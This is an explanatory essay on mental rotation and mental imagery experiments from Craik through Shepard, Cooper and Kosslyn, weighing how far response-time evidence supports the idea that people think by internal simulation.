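# Mental rotation and mental imagery as evidence for internal simulation

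## What does it mean to say that people think by internal simulation?

Mental rotation is imagining an object turned to another orientation. Psychologists infer it from how long people take to answer questions about tilted shapes. It is a form of mental imagery, which is experience that resembles perception but occurs without the matching sensory input, such as picturing a lemon when there isn't one in the room. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists timed people on many imagery tasks, and a good number concluded that people think partly by internal simulation, meaning that they find out what would happen in the world by running through it on an internal representation. People have meant several different things by this claim, and how well the experiments support it depends on which one is meant.

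### A small-scale model in the head

Discussions of internal simulation usually start with *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), by the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik. Craik argued that one of the most fundamental properties of thought is its power to predict, and that the brain may predict by imitating the world. An organism that carried a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives, choose the best and react to a situation before it arose. *What are mental models?* recounts that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had already, in 1896, described reasoning as forming a diagram of the premises and then experimenting on it, though it was Craik who suggested a mechanism.

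Someone who wants to know whether a sofa will go through a door can try it or think it through. On Craik's account, thinking it through takes three steps. The person first translates the sofa and the door into some kind of internal symbols. They then manipulate the symbols to represent tipping the sofa on end, leading with one arm and swinging the back round the frame. Finally, they translate the outcome back into a fact about the furniture or into an action. The answer is roughly the one they would have got by moving the sofa, even though they manipulated only symbols. Craik's own example was a bridge, which an engineer can judge strong enough for a train without building a series of bridges and sending trains over them.

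Craik used "model" much as an engineer would, to mean any physical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates. By this he meant that the model works in the same way as the process in the respects under consideration. One of his examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, an assembly of pulleys on levers that adds together oscillations of different frequencies. The sum follows the height of the tide at a given place, though the machine looks nothing like the sea. "The model need not resemble the real object pictorially," he wrote, a point that much of the later argument overlooked. His theory therefore doesn't require mental pictures. It also allows for thinking in words, since he counted words and numbers among the symbols with which thought parallels events. *Reasoning about possibilities* reports that he took reasoning proper to depend on verbal rules.

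The book offers rather little evidence. Craik observed that modelling demonstrably works as a method of prediction in machines, and that the nervous system appears to have the mechanical resources for it. He conceded that the support from anatomy and electrophysiology was "scanty". He also noted that every working model is an analogy and must break down somewhere, because it has properties the original lacks or lacks some the original has. His argument gives a reason to investigate the idea, which he presented as a hypothesis for others to test.

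### Having images, using images, running a model

When asked how they settled the sofa question, many people describe seeing the sofa tilt. People tend to draw three conclusions from such reports at once. The first is that people have image experiences, and the second is that the images play a part in thinking. The third, which is the only one Craik claimed, is that people think by using a model whose changes mirror changes in the world.

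Hardly anyone now disputes that people experience mental imagery, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* treats this as a virtual truism. It traces much of the confusion in the field to the word "imagery", which writers use for the experience, for a supposed picture in the mind or brain that causes it, and for any inner representation that causes it, whether or not it resembles a picture. Below, the word means the experience.

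It is harder to tell whether images contribute to thinking or just accompany it, as engine noise accompanies driving. *Beyond self-report* describes the worry that imagery is an "epiphenomenal offshoot" of thought, along with an argument that seems to support it. People construct an image from information they already have, so the image cannot tell them anything new. Jean-Paul Sartre and Ludwig Wittgenstein both made similar arguments. The reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives, is that inference starts from what a person already knows and still leads to new knowledge. Someone can know the length of a sofa, the height of its back and the width of a door without knowing whether the sofa will fit through. This is a good reply, but it shows only that images could be useful, not that people use them.

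The claim about models is separate from both. A person might run an accurate model of the sofa without experiencing an image, as the tide predictor presumably does with tides. Another person might see the sofa vividly but get the answer by comparing two remembered numbers. So a report of a vivid image is evidence only that the person had the experience. To show that people use images to reach their answers, an experimenter would need evidence that the answers depend on the images. To show that people are running a model, the experimenter would need evidence about the states their thinking goes through between the question and the answer.

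### One letter in several formats

Suppose someone has to say whether a capital R, rotated a quarter-turn clockwise, is normal or a mirror image. What might be in their head as they decide?

It might contain a *depictive representation*, a picture-like representation in which each part stands for a part of the object and distances are preserved. An example is a grid of cells in which the "on" cells form an R turned on its side, with a long stroke along the top, the bowl hanging from the stroke's right half, and the leg slanting down to the left. Points that are close together on the letter are close together on the grid. The grid has no label reading "R" or "sideways", so a further process has to work out those facts from the pattern of cells.

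Or it might contain a *propositional representation*, a language-like description made of symbols, with no spatial extent of its own: *this is an R; its top points right; the long stroke runs along the upper edge; the bowl joins the stroke's right half*. The link between these symbols and their meaning is arbitrary, as it is for words, so the symbol for the bowl need not be round. *Conceivability and possibility*, drawing on the psychologist Allan Paivio, adds that these descriptions are "amodal", meaning they are not tied to any of the senses. According to *The heterogeneity of mental representation* (Pearson and Kosslyn, 2015), whether people store everything in this form or can also use a depictive one became the central question of what psychologists call the imagery debate.

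A *mental model* is an internal representation whose parts and relations correspond to those of the thing represented. Later theorists required a closer likeness than Craik did. *Reasoning about possibilities* describes a theory in which models are "iconic", meaning that a model's structure matches the structure of the situation as far as possible. A model of the R would have an element each for the stroke, the bowl and the leg, with relations among them for how the pieces join and which way the letter points. The grid of cells meets this definition. Arguably a list of coordinates does too, since every distance within the letter follows from it, although a list has no shape. If so, a description can be a mental model even though it isn't a picture.

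*Mental simulation* means running a mental model through successive states to find out what would happen or how something would look. Here the person would turn the R back from 90 degrees of tilt to 80, then 70, and so on until it stood upright, and then check which side the bowl was on. If the imagined turn works like this, it is an *analog process*, meaning that it passes through intermediate states that correspond to those of the external event. A real letter turning from its side to upright must pass through 45 degrees, and an analog process has a state for 45 degrees too. A person could instead hold only a description of the letter and swap the words in it, "top" for "right" and "left" for "upper". This would yield the upright letter in one substitution, without any mental state that represents the letter at 45 degrees.

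Evidence that a process is analog, meaning that it passes through intermediate states, is not by itself evidence that it operates on a picture. A computer can redraw a picture stored as a grid upright in a single operation. It can also change a description gradually, by rewriting "tilted 90 degrees" as 89, then 88, and so on down to zero.

The remaining term, *world model*, comes from artificial intelligence, where researchers took up Craik's idea. A world model is a representation of an environment, today usually learned, that a system can use to predict what follows from a state and an action. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* gives a human example: people can know that stepping in front of a moving train is a bad idea without trying it. The *transition model* is the part that makes the predictions. It maps a state *s* and an action *a* to the next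 state, *s′ = f(s, a)*. For the R, the state would be "tilted 90 degrees", the action "turn 10 degrees anticlockwise" and the next state "tilted 80 degrees". Simulating means applying *f* repeatedly, using each result as the next starting state. A world model covers far more than one letter, but the operation is the same.

### Why psychologists left the idea alone

When Craik published, many psychologists, especially in the United States, had avoided such claims for decades. The first experimental psychologists had believed that thought consisted of images, and had studied them by introspection, in which trained observers report on their own experience. Then, from 1901, students of Oswald Külpe at Würzburg began to report thoughts without images. One of them, given the word "metre", noticed a peculiar event in consciousness that he could not characterise, and then said "trochee". Edward Titchener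 ran similar experiments in America, and his observers reported the faint images and bodily sensations that his theory predicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that each laboratory's results agreed with its director's views. The observers were often the researchers themselves, and further introspection would not show which side had introspected properly.

John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, thought introspection could not be fixed. In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, Watson (1913) complained that when a result in physics fails to repeat, critics blame the apparatus, whereas in psychology they blame the observer. He proposed a science of stimulus and response that would never use terms such as "mind" or "imagery". In a talk the same year, *Image and Affection in Behavior*, he called the image the "inner stronghold" of introspective psychology and tried to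 explain a difficult case without it. Someone suggests that he borrow a thousand dollars and go abroad for a year, and for days he broods on his research, his debts and whether he can leave his family. Craik would later describe just this kind of trying-out of alternatives. Watson argued that such brooding consists mostly of tiny movements of the larynx, a sort of silent speech. He admitted that no method for observing these movements yet existed, so his explanation was no better tested than the images he wanted to be rid of.

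Arcangeli (2024), in *Mental Imagery*, dates the decline of imagery as an explanation of thought to around the 1920s and attributes it to reports of imageless thinking and the turn to observable behaviour. Behaviourists never refuted the idea of an inner model by experiment, but they removed the terms for it from psychology, so researchers had little reason to test it.

The closest thing to an exception came from research on rats. In 1948 Edward Tolman, a behaviourist at Berkeley, argued that a rat learning a maze acquires a "cognitive map" of it. His rivals thought the rat only strengthens connections between stimuli and responses. In one experiment that supported Tolman, researchers at Iowa let rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explore a Y-shaped maze with food down one arm and water down the other. Later the researchers made some rats hungry and others thirsty. On the first trial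 after that, the hungry rats went more often to the food and the thirsty ones to the water.

*Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (Delmore, 2025) argues that Tolman's map was a metaphor for causal relationships, well within behaviourism, rather than the early mental representation that many textbooks describe. It also argues that Tolman scarcely mentioned the map again in the remaining twelve years of his career. On either reading, the Iowa result concerns what the rats had stored and gives no sign that they mentally simulated anything before choosing an arm.

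### What response times can reveal

To study a mental process as it happened, psychologists needed a measure that did not rely on anyone's description of it, and they found one in reaction time. In *The speed of mental processes* (1868), the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders timed simple reactions and then reactions that also required a decision. He reasoned that the difference between the two times was how long the decision took. This subtraction assumes that adding a stage leaves the other stages unchanged. Sanders's *Reaction processes* reports that by the late 1960s psychologists realised nobody had seriously tested Donders's hypothesis.

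There is a way to avoid adding a new stage, which is to make people repeat the same one a varying number of times. Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, did this with lists of digits. His participants saw between one and six digits, one after another. Two seconds after the last came a warning signal and then a test digit, and they pulled one lever if it had been in the list and another if it had not. They were almost always right, so errors held little information. The times held plenty. Average response time rose in a nearly perfect straight line:

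*T* ≈ 397 + 38*n* milliseconds,

where *n* is the number of digits in memory. A list of one took about 435 milliseconds and a list of six about 625. The fixed 397 covers whatever does not depend on the length of the list, such as seeing the test digit and moving the hand. The slope, 38 milliseconds per digit, is on Sternberg's interpretation the time for one mental comparison.

The line for "yes" answers was about as steep as the line for "no" answers. If people checked the list item by item and stopped when they found a match, they would get through only about half of it, on average, when the answer was yes, and the "yes" line would be half as steep. Sternberg concluded that people scan the entire list even after they have found the digit. His participants were unaware of this. They reported rehearsing the digits silently, but the scan ran about four times as fast as silent speech can go.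 The experiment offered a way to learn about a mental process that people could not describe, which the dispute between Würzburg and Titchener had lacked.

Sternberg recognized that a straight line does not by itself prove that comparisons happen one at a time. If they all start together and the person waits for the slowest, longer lists will also take longer, because a larger set is more likely to include a slow comparison. He calculated the greatest increase that such a process could produce, and his data exceeded it. But this limit holds only if the comparisons run independently, and not if they slow one another down by competing for a shared resource. Response times can rule out particular mechanisms, but several others that fit the same line may remain.

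The same logic extends from items in a list to positions in a movement. If people judge the tilted R by turning it upright at a steady speed, through all the positions in between, then

*T* = *a* + *θ*/*v*,

where *θ* is the tilt, *v* the speed of the imagined turning and *a* the time for everything else. A letter tilted by 120 degrees should need twice as much turning time as one tilted by 60. If people instead swap the words in a description, the tilt should make no difference. A straight line would still leave room for doubt, because, as the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn was to object, people who know that real objects take longer to turn further might simply reproduce those times. But a flat line would have sunk the idea of gradual turning at once, and in 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler published an experiment that could have produced one.

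## What did the mental rotation experiments find?

Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed eight adults pairs of line drawings and asked whether the two objects in each pair had the same shape. In most pairs, the objects faced different ways. Response times rose in a straight line with the angle between the two orientations (the angular disparity). Over the next five years, Shepard, Metzler and Lynn Cooper ran further experiments to find out whether the imagined object passes through the orientations in between.

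### Ten cubes and three elbows

Each object consisted of ten cubes joined face to face to form an arm with three right-angled bends. The two objects were the same in half of the pairs and mirror images in the other half, so that no rotation could make them match. Participants pulled a right-hand lever for "same" and a left-hand lever for "different".

Shepard and Metzler used mirror images for the "different" pairs to keep participants from relying on simpler differences in shape. If the two objects had been unrelated, a participant might have noticed that only one ended in a long straight piece and answered without thinking about orientation. An object and its mirror image have the same number of elbows and pieces of the same lengths, so those features can't distinguish them. The objects also didn't resemble anything familiar.

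A computer at Bell Laboratories drew 18 views of each object, spaced 20 degrees apart around its vertical axis. Shepard and Metzler kept seven of these views for each object, none of which hid any part completely. For half of the "same" pairs, they put two different views side by side, so that the objects differed by a rotation in depth. For the rest, they used one view twice and rotated one copy in the plane of the page. The angle between the two objects ranged from 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 20. Each participant judged 1,600 pairs over eight to ten one-hour sessions and got only 3.2% wrong on average.

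When the two objects had the same orientation, everyone took about one second. When their orientations differed by 180 degrees, participants took between four and six seconds, depending on the person. Shepard and Metzler fitted a curve to each participant's times for each kind of rotation, and in all 16 cases they found a strong linear trend and no significant bend. They could not plot the times for mirror-image pairs by angle, because no rotation makes such objects match. Participants took 3.8 seconds on average for those pairs, nearly a second longer than for the "same" pairs.

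Rotation in depth was no slower than rotation on the page. Turning a drawing on the page leaves its lines and angles unchanged, but when the object turns in depth, some edges shorten, others lengthen and new faces come into view. Anyone mentally turning the flat drawing should have found the depth pairs much harder. Yet the plots of response time against angle had nearly the same height and slope for both kinds of pair. At wide angles the depth pairs were if anything slightly quicker, though four of the eight participants showed no such advantage or were slower on them. People seem to have been working with some representation of the solid object, not of the lines on the card.

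According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Rotation*, these findings seemed to refute the behaviourist doctrine that thought depends entirely on language. The entry also notes that some psychologists have doubted whether the task involves imagery at all, because Shepard and Metzler never told participants to use it.

### How fast do people turn the objects?

The result fits the earlier formula for steady turning, here in the form

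*T* = *a* + *bθ*,

where *θ* is now the angular disparity and *b* the extra time for each degree, so that the speed of any imagined turning is 1/*b*. With *a* at about one second, the fastest participant's times rose by three seconds over 180 degrees and the slowest participant's by five:

*b* = 3/180 ≈ 0.017 seconds per degree, or 60 degrees a second;

*b* = 5/180 ≈ 0.028 seconds per degree, or 36 degrees a second.

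Shepard and Metzler put the average rate at "roughly 60°" a second, which is odd because that was the fastest participant's rate. The times they quote are rounded, so the discrepancy may be smaller than it looks. But their other averages also suggest a lower rate. The "same" pairs took about 2.9 seconds on average, and their average disparity was 90 degrees. Subtracting the first second leaves 1.9 seconds for 90 degrees, or about 47 degrees a second. Kanbe (1997), in *Factors Affecting the Rates of Mental Rotation*, gives slopes from Metzler and Shepard's longer 1974 report. These work out to 57 degrees a second for depth pairs and about 50 for pairs turned on the page. The average rate was therefore probably closer to 50 degrees a second than 60.

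Shepard and Metzler tentatively inferred that rotation itself might take up 80% of a typical response time, rather than preparing for it or searching for the right way to turn. In some blocks of trials, every pair involved the same kind of rotation, so participants knew the axis and direction before they saw the drawings. In other blocks, the two kinds of rotation came in random order. Knowing in advance cut response times by no more than 20%.

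That estimate looks too high. Even at zero disparity, participants needed about a second to take in the drawings, compare them and pull a lever. That second is about a third of the average response time, so rotation could take up 80% of the time only at the widest angles, where responses took about five seconds.

All eight participants said that they had imagined one object turned into the orientation of the other, that they could not do this faster than a certain speed, and that they found every axis equally easy. Shepard and Metzler warned that such reports "must be interpreted with caution". They were in a better position than the introspectionists at Würzburg, since they could compare the reports with response times, which didn't depend on participants' descriptions, and the two agreed fairly well. For mirror-image pairs, however, participants typically said that they had lined up one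 end of an object with the matching end of the other, and then noticed that the free ends still didn't match. This sounds more like comparing parts than turning a whole object, and critics later based rival explanations of the straight line on that difference.

Later work has reproduced the linear relationship between rotation angle and response time. *A New Procedure and Stimulus Set for Examining Cross-Modality Mental Rotation* had people compare shapes across sight and touch, using 3-D printed figures inspired by the originals. Response times again rose linearly, implying a rotation speed of about 42 degrees a second, although people made many more errors than they do when they can see both shapes.

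### Preparing for a letter before it appears

Something other than gradual turning could also produce a straight line. Perhaps the comparison just gets harder as the angle grows, and the difficulty happens to increase evenly.

Cooper and Shepard (1973), in *The time required to prepare for a rotated stimulus*, tested this by letting people do the mental rotation in advance. Eight participants saw one letter or digit at a time (G, J, R, 2, 5 or 7), tilted by a multiple of 60 degrees, and pressed a button to say whether it was normal or a mirror image. When they had no advance information about what would appear, they took about 500 milliseconds if the character was upright and about 1,000 if it was upside down.

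On other trials, Cooper and Shepard gave two cues. For two seconds, participants saw an upright outline of the character they were about to judge. Then an arrow showed where its top would point. The arrow stayed on for 100, 400, 700 or 1,000 milliseconds before the tilted character replaced it. Participants didn't know whether the character would be normal or reversed, so they could prepare only for the tilt, not the answer.

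When the arrow lasted a full second, people took about 400 milliseconds to respond, whether the letter was upright, on its side or upside down. They had done the part of the work that depends on the angle before the letter appeared. If tilted letters were just hard to judge, they would have stayed hard however much warning people had.

The results with shorter cues make this interpretation more convincing. With 100 milliseconds of warning about the tilt, the curve was nearly as steep as with no warning, though about 100 milliseconds lower, presumably because people already knew which character to expect. With 700 milliseconds of warning, the extra time reappeared mainly at the largest tilts, which is what one would expect if people had started with an upright image and run out of time before turning it far enough. People also reported that a second was enough to turn their image upside down,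 that 700 milliseconds often wasn't, and that 100 milliseconds generally left no time to turn it at all.

Cooper and Shepard also ran a control condition in which participants saw the outline already tilted and did not need to rotate it mentally. They answered only about 20 milliseconds faster than after the one-second arrow, so an image they had rotated themselves was almost as useful as one shown already rotated.

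So preparing for a large tilt takes longer than preparing for a small one. But we can't tell from these results what happens during the preparation. A person might hold an upright R in mind and then, after a delay that grows with the angle, replace it all at once with a tilted R.

### Why the line for letters bends

When people had no warning, the letter times rose unevenly with tilt. The first 60 degrees added little, and the last 60 added a good deal. Cooper and Shepard attributed this to letters having a natural upright position, which the cube figures lack. People may not bother to rotate a letter that is only slightly tilted.

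Hock and Tromley (1978), in *Mental rotation and perceptual uprightness*, turned this into a prediction. They proposed that a letter still looks upright as long as its highest and lowest points are the ones that people remember as its top and bottom. By this rule, a tall, thin L still looks upright at 72 degrees of tilt but not at 108, while a perfectly round G has stopped looking upright by 36. When nine participants judged such letters, the response times for C and G rose with tilt in a nearly straight line, while those for L and J curved, as did those for F and R, though less markedly. From 108 degrees on, where none of the letters looks upright, the lines for all three pairs were straight and almost parallel. This suggests that people mentally rotate a letter only as far as they need to.

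Shape probably doesn't fully explain the curve. Koriat and Norman (1985), in *Mental rotation and visual familiarity*, found the curve for normal letters but a largely straight line for mirror-image ones. A reversed L has its top and bottom in the same places as an ordinary L, so Hock and Tromley's rule would predict a curve for both. Tarr and Pinker (1989), in *Mental Rotation and Orientation-Dependence in Shape Recognition*, discuss the alternative that people remember familiar letters at several tilts because they have read them at those tilts. This could explain the straight line for reversed letters, which hardly anyone has practice reading.

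The letter task also raises the question of what rotation is for. To turn an R upright, a person has to know where its top is, which seems to require recognising it first. Tarr and Pinker report that Cooper found people could identify characters about equally fast at every tilt, but took longer to tell a tilted letter from its mirror image. Tarr and Pinker then tested unfamiliar shapes. They taught people several new shapes, each in one orientation, and had them name the shapes at other tilts. At first, naming times rose with tilt about as steeply as in the classic experiments. With practice, people became almost equally fast at all the tilts they had practised, but they were slow again at new tilts, and slower the further those were from a practised one. People may rotate a shape mainly when they have no suitable stored view of it.

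### Interrupting an imagined turn

Cooper (1976), in *Demonstration of a mental analog of an external rotation*, looked for the intermediate states directly. If someone is imagining a shape turning, and their image has reached 90 degrees when a real shape appears, they should be able to judge a real shape at 90 degrees immediately. For a shape at any other angle, they should need to turn the image further first.

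For this, Cooper needed to know how far each person's mental image would have rotated at any given moment. The six participants had judged tilted polygons in Cooper's earlier experiments. Cooper calculated a speed for each person with each shape from how steeply their response times had risen with the angle of tilt. On average, they had taken 1.74 milliseconds per degree. At that rate, an image would reach 120 degrees after about 209 milliseconds.

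In each trial, the participant saw the outline of a polygon for two seconds, in the orientation they had first learned it in. The outline vanished, and they imagined it turning clockwise inside an empty circle at whatever pace felt comfortable. Then a test shape appeared, and they pressed a button to say whether it was the original or its mirror image. On 144 of the 252 trials, the test shape appeared at the angle the imagined polygon should have just reached. On the other 108, it was 60, 120 or 180 degrees away.

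When the test shape matched the expected angle, participants took about 520 milliseconds however far the image had supposedly travelled. The averages for all twelve orientations fell within 32 milliseconds of one another. When it didn't match, their times followed a steep line:

*T* ≈ 535 + 1.59*d* milliseconds,

where *d* is the angle between the test shape and the expected orientation. A shape half a turn away from where the image should have been took about 286 milliseconds longer. The slope is close to the 1.74 that Cooper had measured earlier, which is what one would expect if people made up the difference by turning some more.

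This is much better evidence than the 1971 line. In Shepard and Metzler's experiment, disparity was a property of the drawings, so anything that makes widely disparate drawings hard to compare could have produced the result. In Cooper's experiment, participants judged the same polygon at the same tilt quickly at one moment and slowly at another, so the difference must have come from the participant's state when the polygon appeared. These experienced participants also hadn't learned to spot some feature that gives a mirror image away at any angle, because then they would have judged the unexpected shapes as quickly as the rest.

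Cooper also tested whether participants could have produced these results without passing through every orientation. In the earlier experiments they had seen the polygons only at multiples of 60 degrees, so they might have memorised those six views and switched from one to the next. On 36 of the trials, Cooper therefore presented the test shape halfway between two of these angles, where participants had never seen it. Someone switching between memorised views would then always be at least 30 degrees off, which should add about 48 milliseconds at the measured rate. Cooper found no significant difference between new and familiar angles.

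Cooper's experiment gives good reason to think that an imagined turn of 60 degrees passes through at least one intermediate state. That makes the process coarsely analog by the definition in the previous section. Cooper did not conclude that the turn is perfectly smooth. It could proceed in jumps of up to 30 degrees, and Cooper saw no feasible way to tell small jumps from continuous motion.

Tarr and Pinker describe another result from Shepard's group that supports this. The researchers gave people extensive practice at rotating shapes in one direction, then showed them shapes tilted slightly past 180 degrees. A shape at 200 degrees, for example, can be turned back through 200 degrees one way or 160 the other. Response times clustered around the two values expected for the long and short routes. Both routes start and finish at the same orientations, so the difference in time seems to come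 from the path.

The main weakness of Cooper's experiment is that it used a few highly practised participants who were told to imagine a rotation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these instructions as an advantage because they connect the response times to imagery that people produce on purpose. It also notes a risk that participants were trying to produce the results they thought the experimenter wanted. Pylyshyn's objection that people may be reproducing their tacit knowledge of turning objects applies most strongly to experiments of this kind.

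### Do complicated shapes turn more slowly?

Cooper also chose polygons because they could show whether people turn an image as a whole or piece by piece. Each extra corner should add to the time per degree if people work piece by piece, but not if they turn the whole image at once. In 1975 Cooper compared polygons with 6 to 24 corners. Kanbe reports that the times rose by 2.1 milliseconds per degree and that the number of corners made no difference.

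People might still have simplified the shapes by rotating three or four distinctive corners and forgetting the rest. Cooper (1976), in *Individual differences in visual comparison processes*, describes an experiment conducted with Peter Podgorny that made this strategy unreliable. Participants imagined a polygon turned to a given angle and pressed a key when they had finished. They then saw a test shape, which was either the same polygon, its mirror image or a version with some of the corners shifted. The shifts ranged from obvious to very slight, so anyone who remembered only a few corners would have missed many of them. According to Kanbe, participants still took no longer to imagine rotating complicated polygons than simple ones.

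But Cooper and Podgorny had reused the same participants, each of whom had by then made more than 4,800 judgements about those polygons. Results with less familiar objects were different. Yuille and Steiger (1982), in *Nonholistic processing in mental rotation*, returned to the cube figures and noticed that, for rotations about the vertical axis, people need only the bottom half of the object to answer correctly. They told one group of participants this halfway through. That group's estimated speed rose from 60 to 143 degrees a second, while an uninformed group's rose only from 72 to 88. Ignoring half of an object should not help much if people rotate the whole object at a speed that doesn't depend on its complexity. Cooper's result therefore seems to hold for flat shapes that people know extremely well, and it would be unwise to extend it to rotation in general.

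Rotation speeds vary widely, from around 50 degrees a second for the cube figures to about 330 for letters and about 480 for Cooper's polygons. Some of this variation comes from the task rather than the object. Yuille and Steiger report from their earlier work that the same people managed 95 degrees a second when they could see two cube figures side by side, and 487 when they had memorised one of them. The slope in Shepard and Metzler's task probably includes other work that grows with the angle, such as looking back and forth between the drawings. It is hard to believe that an image turns five times faster just because only one object is on display. If the slope does include other work, 50 degrees a second reflects more than the speed at which people turn an image.

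### In what sense does the process match a rotation?

Shepard described the match between mental and physical rotation as a *second-order isomorphism*, a correspondence of structure in which the relations among internal representations match the relations among the objects. For example, a square is more like a rectangle than it is like a star, so the internal state for "square" should be more like the state for "rectangle" than the state for "star". None of these states needs to have a shape, whereas in a first-order isomorphism the representation of a square would itself be square. Similarly, nothing in the head has to turn during mental rotation. Shepard's account is close to Craik's idea of a shared relation-structure.

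For a rotation, the correspondence is that a person's mental states occur in the same order as the object's orientations. Cooper defined being in the state for 60 degrees as being especially ready to judge a real shape that appears at 60 degrees, which an experimenter can check. Cooper added that the internal representation need not have the same structure as the object.

In 1979, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton credited Shepard and his co-workers with showing that the intermediate states of an imagined rotation correspond to intermediate orientations of the object. But both men recognised that this does not show that the representation is laid out in space as the object is. A description that people update a few degrees at a time could produce the same response times.

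## What did the other imagery experiments of the 1960s and 1970s find?

The rotation experiments left open whether people hold the imagined object in mind as something like a picture. In the 1960s, several other psychologists asked whether imagery helps people remember and whether it interferes with seeing. In the 1970s, Stephen Kosslyn tried to measure images directly, as if they had distances, sizes and edges. By 1979, Kosslyn and colleagues had written a computer program that reproduced many of the results.

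### Words that are easy to picture

*On Picturing a Candle* (MacKisack, Aldworth and colleagues, 2016) credits Allan Paivio, along with Shepard and Kosslyn, with turning scientific attention back to imagery. In Paivio's experiments on verbal memory, people learned pairs of nouns and later tried to recall the second noun of each pair when given the first. Some nouns were concrete, like "piano", and others were abstract, like "justice". People remembered concrete nouns better, and the concreteness of the first noun mattered more than that of the second.

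*Imagery and paired-associate recognition* describes Paivio's explanation, the "conceptual peg" hypothesis. A concrete noun readily evokes an image, and the learner attaches the other noun to it. Someone learning "piano–justice" might picture a judge playing the piano. Later, the word "piano" brings back that image, including the judge. Someone learning "justice–piano" could form the same image, but "justice" is a poor cue for it because it doesn't evoke anything in particular.

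Concreteness matters most in the first word of a pair. Differences in meaningfulness don't show this pattern, so meaningfulness alone doesn't seem to explain the advantage of concrete nouns. Pictures, which supply an image directly, also work better than the names of the things they show.

These results support the claim that images contribute to thinking, at least when the thinking is remembering. The support is indirect, because Paivio relied on ratings of how easily each word evokes an image, and some other property of easily pictured words could explain the results. The results have no bearing on whether people run mental models, because the imagined judge at the piano doesn't have to move and the learner isn't trying to find out what would happen next.

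### Imagining while doing something else

Lee Brooks, at McMaster University in Canada, looked for interference between tasks. Two tasks that need the same mental machinery should be harder to do together than two that need different machinery.

In 1967 Brooks compared reading a message with listening to it. People who were visualising what the message described did worse when they read it, even if they had already seen the thing described. When Brooks got them to treat the message as a string of words to learn by rote, reading worked better than listening, so reading was not just the harder way to take in a message. Brooks suggested that reading and visualising might compete for the same visual pathways in the brain, or that reading might keep people thinking in words and so hinder them from converting the message into any other form.

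Brooks's better-known experiment, from 1968, avoided this ambiguity by having people work from memory. They pictured a block capital F and went round its outline corner by corner, answering "yes" if the corner was at the very top or bottom of the letter and "no" if it was in between. In a second task, they held a sentence in mind and went through it word by word, answering "yes" for each noun and "no" for everything else. In both tasks, they answered either aloud or by pointing to printed Ys and Ns scattered down a page.

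People took much longer to answer by pointing than by speaking when the task involved the letter, but longer by speaking when it involved the sentence. If pointing were just a clumsy way to answer, it would have slowed both tasks. People seem to have kept the letter in a form that competes with looking and pointing, and the sentence in a form that competes with speech.

Brooks's result is better evidence than Paivio's that people use something like an image to do the task. But pointing requires a sense of place as well as eyesight, so the two tasks may have interfered with each other because both used spatial information rather than anything picture-like. Brooks also timed whole sequences of answers, so we can't tell from the times what happened between one corner and the next.

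Sydney Segal and Vincent Fusella (1970) tested whether an image can hide a real sight. They asked people to imagine either a sight, such as a tree, or a sound, such as a telephone ringing. Meanwhile, the participants tried to detect a faint signal, which was either a small blue arrow or a chord on a harmonica. Segal and Fusella measured performance by

*d′* = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms),

where hits are the proportion of signals that people report, false alarms are the proportion of empty trials on which they report one anyway, and *z* converts each proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. Someone with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a *d′* of about 2. A person who becomes readier to say "yes" will have more of both, so *d′* measures how well people can tell signals from nothing, separately from how willing they are to guess.

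Visual imagery impaired detection of the arrow more than detection of the chord, while auditory imagery impaired detection of the chord more. General distraction can't explain why the impairment was greater when the image and the signal involved the same sense. Segal and Fusella proposed that imagery increases activity in the pathway for that sense, and that people confuse this activity with the signal.

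Later experiments found that the location of the image matters too. In *Imagery-induced interference on a visual detection task*, Craver-Lemley and Arterberry had people imagine a bar or a figure 1. The image interfered with detection only when it overlapped the target, and this interference disappeared when the target could appear in more places. Reeves found in *Multiplicative noise in the Perky effect* that images can also help. People judged whether one line was to the left or right of another while imagining further lines around them. The imagined lines improved performance when *d′* was below 0.6 and worsened it when *d′* was above 1.

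These findings suggest that the experience of imagery resembles perception closely enough to interact with it. They provide little evidence about whether images contribute to thinking, because participants weren't using their images to work anything out.

### Scanning a boat and an island

In 1973 Kosslyn published an experiment on how people examine a mental image. Participants memorised drawings, including one of a speedboat. They then focused on one end of the remembered drawing and had to say whether the drawing contained a particular part. The further the part was from that end, the longer they took.

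The drawings had a flaw, however, because longer distances had more parts along them. Someone shifting attention from the boat's motor to its porthole passes the rear deck and part of the cabin, and to reach the more distant anchor they also pass the front deck and the bow. Participants might therefore have been going through a list of parts in order. This explanation is quite plausible because another group in the same study, asked to remember a verbal description, also took longer for more distant parts, though they found the task much harder.

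Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball (1978), in *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, separated the effect of distance from that of the number of items. Twelve students pictured three letters on a line, focused on one end, then scanned to a named letter and said whether it was upper or lower case. On the original drawing, the named letter was about 5, 10 or 15 centimetres from that end, with zero, one or two other letters in between. Every distance occurred equally often with every number of letters. Greater distance and more intervening letters each increased response times, and neither changed the effect of the other. A simple ordered list would explain only the effect of the number of letters.

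Two of the twelve students had noticed that longer distances took longer. To make the pattern harder to guess or fake, the researchers drew a map of an imaginary island with seven objects on it: a hut, a tree, a rock, a well, a lake, some sand and some grass. They placed them so that the distances between the 21 pairs of objects all differed by at least half a centimetre. Eleven new students practised drawing the map from memory until every object was within 0.64 centimetres of its correct position.

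In each trial, the student pictured the whole map and focused on one named object, then heard a second word. If the word named an object on the map, they imagined a black speck flying to it in a straight line, as fast as possible without becoming invisible, and pressed a button when it arrived. If the object wasn't on the map, they pressed a different button.

Response times rose in a straight line with distance, with a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was based on times averaged over the students, so individual students' times presumably fit the line less closely. Several students said they had slowed down over short distances because four of the objects were crowded together, but their times showed no such slowing.

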